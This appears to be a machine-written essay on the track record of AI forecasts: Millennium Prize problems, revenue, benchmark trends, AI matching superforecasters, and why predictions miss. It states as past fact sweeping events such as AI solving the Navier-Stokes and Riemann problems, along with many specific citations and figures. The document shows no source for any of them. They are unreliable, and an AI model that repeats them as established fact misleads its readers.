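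### The Millennium Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous mathematics problems. The mathematician Grigori Perelman solved one before AI had made any progress on the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a second, by showing that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". Anthropic's model Claude solved a third, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

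| Forecaster | Forecast for AI solving such a problem |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | as likely as not by about 2054 |
| The AI developer Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI "o-series" model would do it in 2025 |
| Todd | 7% chance by December 2027 |
| Top human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | 5% chance by the end of 2026 |

The last of these predictions, which Alexander reports, is the most surprising because the forecasters made it only weeks or months before the event. Its squared error was 0.90, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. McLau was also wrong, but only by about nine months, and had a lower squared error (0.36) on a question that resolved no.

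AI was hard to predict partly because forecasters didn't know how much effort a company would put into a problem. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. A single agent would need about a century to do that much work. A forecaster who tried the latest model on a hard problem for an afternoon would have learned little about what it could do at that scale.

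Todd says another reason for the 7% is that he had expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

### Predictions that came too early

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) begins with a 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1965 Simon expected machines to do any work a person could do within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected humanlike computers by around 2010.

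More recent predictions have failed in similar ways. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk promised a million self-driving Tesla taxis by the end of 2020. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but some companies that promised them, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, have given up.

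Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades public predictions for that year and finds that most were too optimistic. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. In March, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Another commentator expected an agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. The sceptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would complete more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025.

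AI Forecast Ledger counts one hit, the Olympiad gold, and four misses among its settled predictions. But it covers "the loudest public predictions", and the Archive accepts only wrong or undecided ones. Taylor acknowledges a similar problem, since people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot. These lists show that famous people often promise too much, but they can't be used to estimate how often forecasts about AI are too high.

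Many of these misses were about timing. Todd calculates that when an AI company leader promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superhuman within three years, also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, later raised that estimate to 75%. At that pace, a step the scenario places two years away would take two years and eight months. They were grading their own work, but Todd, who didn't help write the scenario, considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

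The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini collected forecasts about AI from readers and found that both sceptics and enthusiasts were overconfident. A forecaster can be overconfident without leaning in either direction, by giving ranges that are too narrow. The researchers in Grace's second survey made this mistake with eight milestones, which fell outside the ranges they had given.

### Benchmarks, revenue and work

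A common summary of this record is that people underestimate what AI can do on tests and overestimate its effect on the economy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, said that models are becoming impressive at the rate optimists predict and useful at the rate sceptics predict.

Revenue is an exception, and was the worst underestimate in the AI Digest survey. The three companies' annualised revenue grew about 4.8 times in 2025, while many respondents assumed it would double or triple. They also started from an out-of-date figure in the survey, but tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still give only $19 billion. Even *AI 2027*, whose predictions were too fast on most measures, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

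Companies can spend a lot on AI without replacing many workers. Most forecasters expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. The overestimates came from people who predicted mass replacement of office workers within months.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives evidence that benchmark results can mislead. It compares two estimates of the longest task, measured in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. One is extrapolated from the benchmark of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and the other is based on figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research work. The benchmark-based estimate is 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmark tasks have clear goals and automatic checks, which company research often lacks, so the two estimates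 measure different things. The companies' figures deserve more weight in planning for AI's effects on jobs.

Politics and public opinion have been harder to predict than either technology or revenue. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of *AI 2027*'s writers, published a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the story correctly described chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI agents. But the story also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split between ideological camps, which mostly did not happen. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but the laboratories still compete. The AI Digest respondents expected public concern to rise more than three times as high as it did.

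Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's test scores and customers' spending on it would rise, and overestimated how soon it would work unsupervised in the real world. Their predictions of how societies would respond have been unreliable.

### When AI would match human forecasters

People have also made predictions about AI forecasting, and many gave dates. In 2025 the election forecaster Nate Silver said on a podcast that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two years. The table lists these with later forecasts.

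| Source | Published | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | 2025 | 2035–2040 |
| Cowen | 2025 | 2026–2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, trend line | October 2025 | November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028) |
| The same, updated | early 2026 | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) |
| Superforecasters on the expert panel | February 2026 | 2028 |
| Experts on the panel | February 2026 | 2030 |
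| Public on the panel | February 2026 | 2033 |
| Metaculus, trend line | 2026 | June 2027 |

The institute based its date on a simple extrapolation. Bastani and colleagues reported that the best AI system run in October 2025 had a Brier score 0.015 better than that of the best system a year earlier, and 0.017 worse than that of superforecasters. At that rate, AI would close the gap in 1.1 years, or by November 2026. The researchers also expected AI to match superforecasters in June on dataset questions and in August on market questions.

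AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and one system passed them on market questions at the end of June. In July the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity overall, which means the gap in scores was smaller than the margin of error. The trend line had projected that average scores would meet four months later, in November. Parity comes before the scores meet, and the best system was still slightly behind in July, so the scores may have met close to November.

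The fairness of the comparison with people from 2024 is still disputed, but Metaculus's contests support a similar date, since Wilson found no significant difference between the best bots and the professionals in summer 2026. If parity means a difference too small to detect, the bots reached it about a year before Metaculus's date of June 2027, but that date could still be right if parity means scoring at least as well as the professionals.

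Cowen's forecast was right by the first definition and has another year to come true by the second. Silver's was about nine years too slow if the test is parity on ordinary yes-or-no questions. He could be right only about something broader, such as forecasting several decades ahead or deciding which questions to ask. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but withdrew that view a year later.

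The panel's question was harder because it was about when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, not just match it. No system had clearly done that by August. All three dates could therefore still be right, though for 2033 to be right, AI would now have to stay just short of the target for seven years.

Superforecasters, who usually expect less from AI than experts do, gave the earliest date of the three groups. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warns against reading this as confidence in AI. Several superforecasters thought the benchmark's design would make an early AI win likely. One noted that with new systems tested every two weeks, some system would eventually pass by chance. Another expected the last stretch to be "brutally hard" because it takes restraint and good calibration on all kinds of strange questions.

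A straight line through past scores did better than Silver and at least as well as anyone except perhaps Cowen. It used a single well-defined measure, which was an advantage, but its 95% interval still covered almost two years. The same method can't show how far AI will go beyond people. In July, Astral Codex Ten extended Metaculus's trend and concluded that the best bots would match top professionals in about six months and be well past them a year later. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves calls this too credulous because he expects progress to flatten as forecasts approach the limit that chance puts on accuracy.

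### Why forecasts about AI go wrong

Good forecasters usually start by assuming that things will stay as they are. Metaculus tells its bots to put extra weight on the status quo, which works well for coups, treaties and court cases. In AI, performance changes quickly, but its rate of growth stays fairly steady. Todd admits misjudging this. On the curve that AI benchmarks tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who had seen a score rise from 5% to 10% in a year and added another five points would predict 15%, when the curve implied 20%.

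Growth rates sometimes change too. AI progress sped up in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster rate would last, and Todd often forecast a rate about halfway between the old and the new.

In January 2026, the best AI model could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed 24, with an 80% chance of staying below about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that a new model had reached about 12 hours by early March. Reaching 24 would take only one more doubling in the remaining ten months, and the previous doubling had taken less than three. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5 to 66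 hours, so the jump may have been smaller than it looked. Cotra still judged the January forecast much too conservative.

A detailed model can fail because one number is wrong. In 2020 Cotra estimated when AI would match people by dividing the computation it would need by the growth in the computation available, and the estimate centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a later review by John Crox, which found that Cotra and a successor, Tom Davidson, had been close on spending and chip prices. But they assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of computation 30% more effective every year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

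Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. If AI needs a trillion times more of it than in 2020, getting there would take about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives a factor of 8.3 a year and about 13 years, so nearly all the difference comes from that one assumption. Cotra had said it was the part of the model she had researched least, and had based it mainly on one paper about image recognition. Crox's corrected version of Davidson's model gives 2030. Nobody knows yet whether that date is right, and it should come with a wide range because changing one number can move the model's forecast by eight or nine years.

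Vague milestones make it hard to learn from mistakes, because people who disagreed can each count the same outcome as a success. People still argue about whether AI was "smarter than any single human" at the end of 2025, because it was far better than most people at some things and far worse at others. The verdict on Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code depends on whether one counts lines or the work of deciding what to write.

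People also tend to remember the failed forecasts that support their views. Someone who expects rapid progress will recall the 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem, and a sceptic will recall Hinton's prediction about radiologists. Todd's list has the same weakness. He includes several forecasts that turned out well, but most of the forecasts in his article come from subjects that he and his readers follow, such as mathematics and coding, where progress has been fastest.

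### Whether the misses could be bad luck

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", where methods that work in every other field fail. Some of the experts he consulted disagree that there is a problem. Even when forecasters are well calibrated, some events they give a 5% chance will happen, and if those events have a common cause, they will happen together.

This reply is correct about long lists of misses. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones a 5% chance, and all ten depend on whether one new training method works. There is then a 95% chance that none happens and a 5% chance that all ten do. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but will look terrible if all ten happen. If the milestones were independent, the chance of all ten happening would be about one in ten trillion. The length of Todd's list is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, because a faster trend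 since 2024 could have produced most of the misses.

The reply works less well for misses in different years. After a surprise, a good forecaster starts again from the new level of AI and the new rate of progress. The next forecast should then be equally likely to be too high or too low, even if the questions within each year are closely linked. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold 2% in 2022, set their revenue forecast too low in 2025, and were part of the group that gave a Millennium Problem 5% in 2026. If the first and last forecasts were independent and fairly chosen, they would imply a chance of about one in a thousand that both events would happen.

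These two failures weren't fairly chosen, since anyone looking for failures would pick them. A proper test would take every AI event that a group of forecasters had given a chance of 5% or less and count how many happened. *Through a Glass Darkly* describes the nearest thing to such a test, an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The community's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the AI ones. This suggests that AI is harder to forecast but far from hopeless, although these particular AI questions may just have been more difficult, and the analysis is several years old.

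Todd (2025) reports that by April 2025 all five kinds of expert he reviewed had shortened their estimates of the time until human-level AI. If forecasters can predict which way their next revision will go, they should make it now. A long series of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that people revised too little each time, although a run of real surprises would produce the same pattern.

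The evidence indicates that superforecasters and AI researchers tended to underestimate AI's technical progress between 2022 and 2026. This doesn't mean planners should now add a fixed correction to every forecast. Todd says he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards, and his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

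### AI forecasts of AI

There is little sign so far that AI forecasters predict AI progress better than people do, although they might be expected to, since they can track hundreds of benchmarks and have no career to protect. Alexander reports that AI forecasters and the best human forecasters gave the same 5% estimate for a Millennium Problem, and that AI systems have underestimated AI, as people have.

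AI forecasters may underestimate AI progress because of how developers build them. Language models learn from text written before their training ended, most of which describes much weaker AI. They can search for newer results, but the articles they find are by the same experts whose forecasts were too low, and prompts that favour the status quo lower their forecasts further. Developers could instead tell an AI to extrapolate growth rates when it answers questions about AI. That would have helped in 2025, but it would make forecasts far too high if progress slowed.

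FutureSearch's AI put the chance of a verified US-China treaty to slow down AI at 1%, and Preseen's put it at 2.2%. Alexander rejected both forecasts, partly because of the lack of a record on such unusual questions. He also argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have beaten superforecasters at predicting AI.

That second argument is weaker than it sounds, because those experts built their record by forecasting technical progress, and a treaty is a political event. Nardo's comparison suggests that they do worst on politics. The best evidence for AI forecasters, by contrast, comes from questions about elections, wars and diplomacy. Verified treaties between rival powers are also rare, so a low starting estimate makes sense.

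Still, 1% or 2% could be too low. The chance of a treaty depends partly on how much AI frightens governments and how fast it improves, and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress. Circumstances have also changed since Astral Codex Ten published the forecasts. President Xi visited Washington in September, and ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that analysts saw AI as a shared risk for the two countries, with competition still looming.

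Human forecasters have since considered a broader question. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that a Swift Centre panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing of any kind, including voluntary restraint by companies, would delay highly advanced AI by at least a year. Such a slowdown could happen in many ways without a treaty, let alone one with cryptographic checks, so this forecast doesn't conflict with Preseen's 2.2%.

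Alexander could also have accepted the AI's estimate and kept supporting the campaign. The decision depends on how much the campaign would raise the chance of a treaty and how much harm a treaty would prevent. If a donor thought the campaign could raise the chance from 1% to 2%, and that a treaty would greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, the campaign could still be worth funding.
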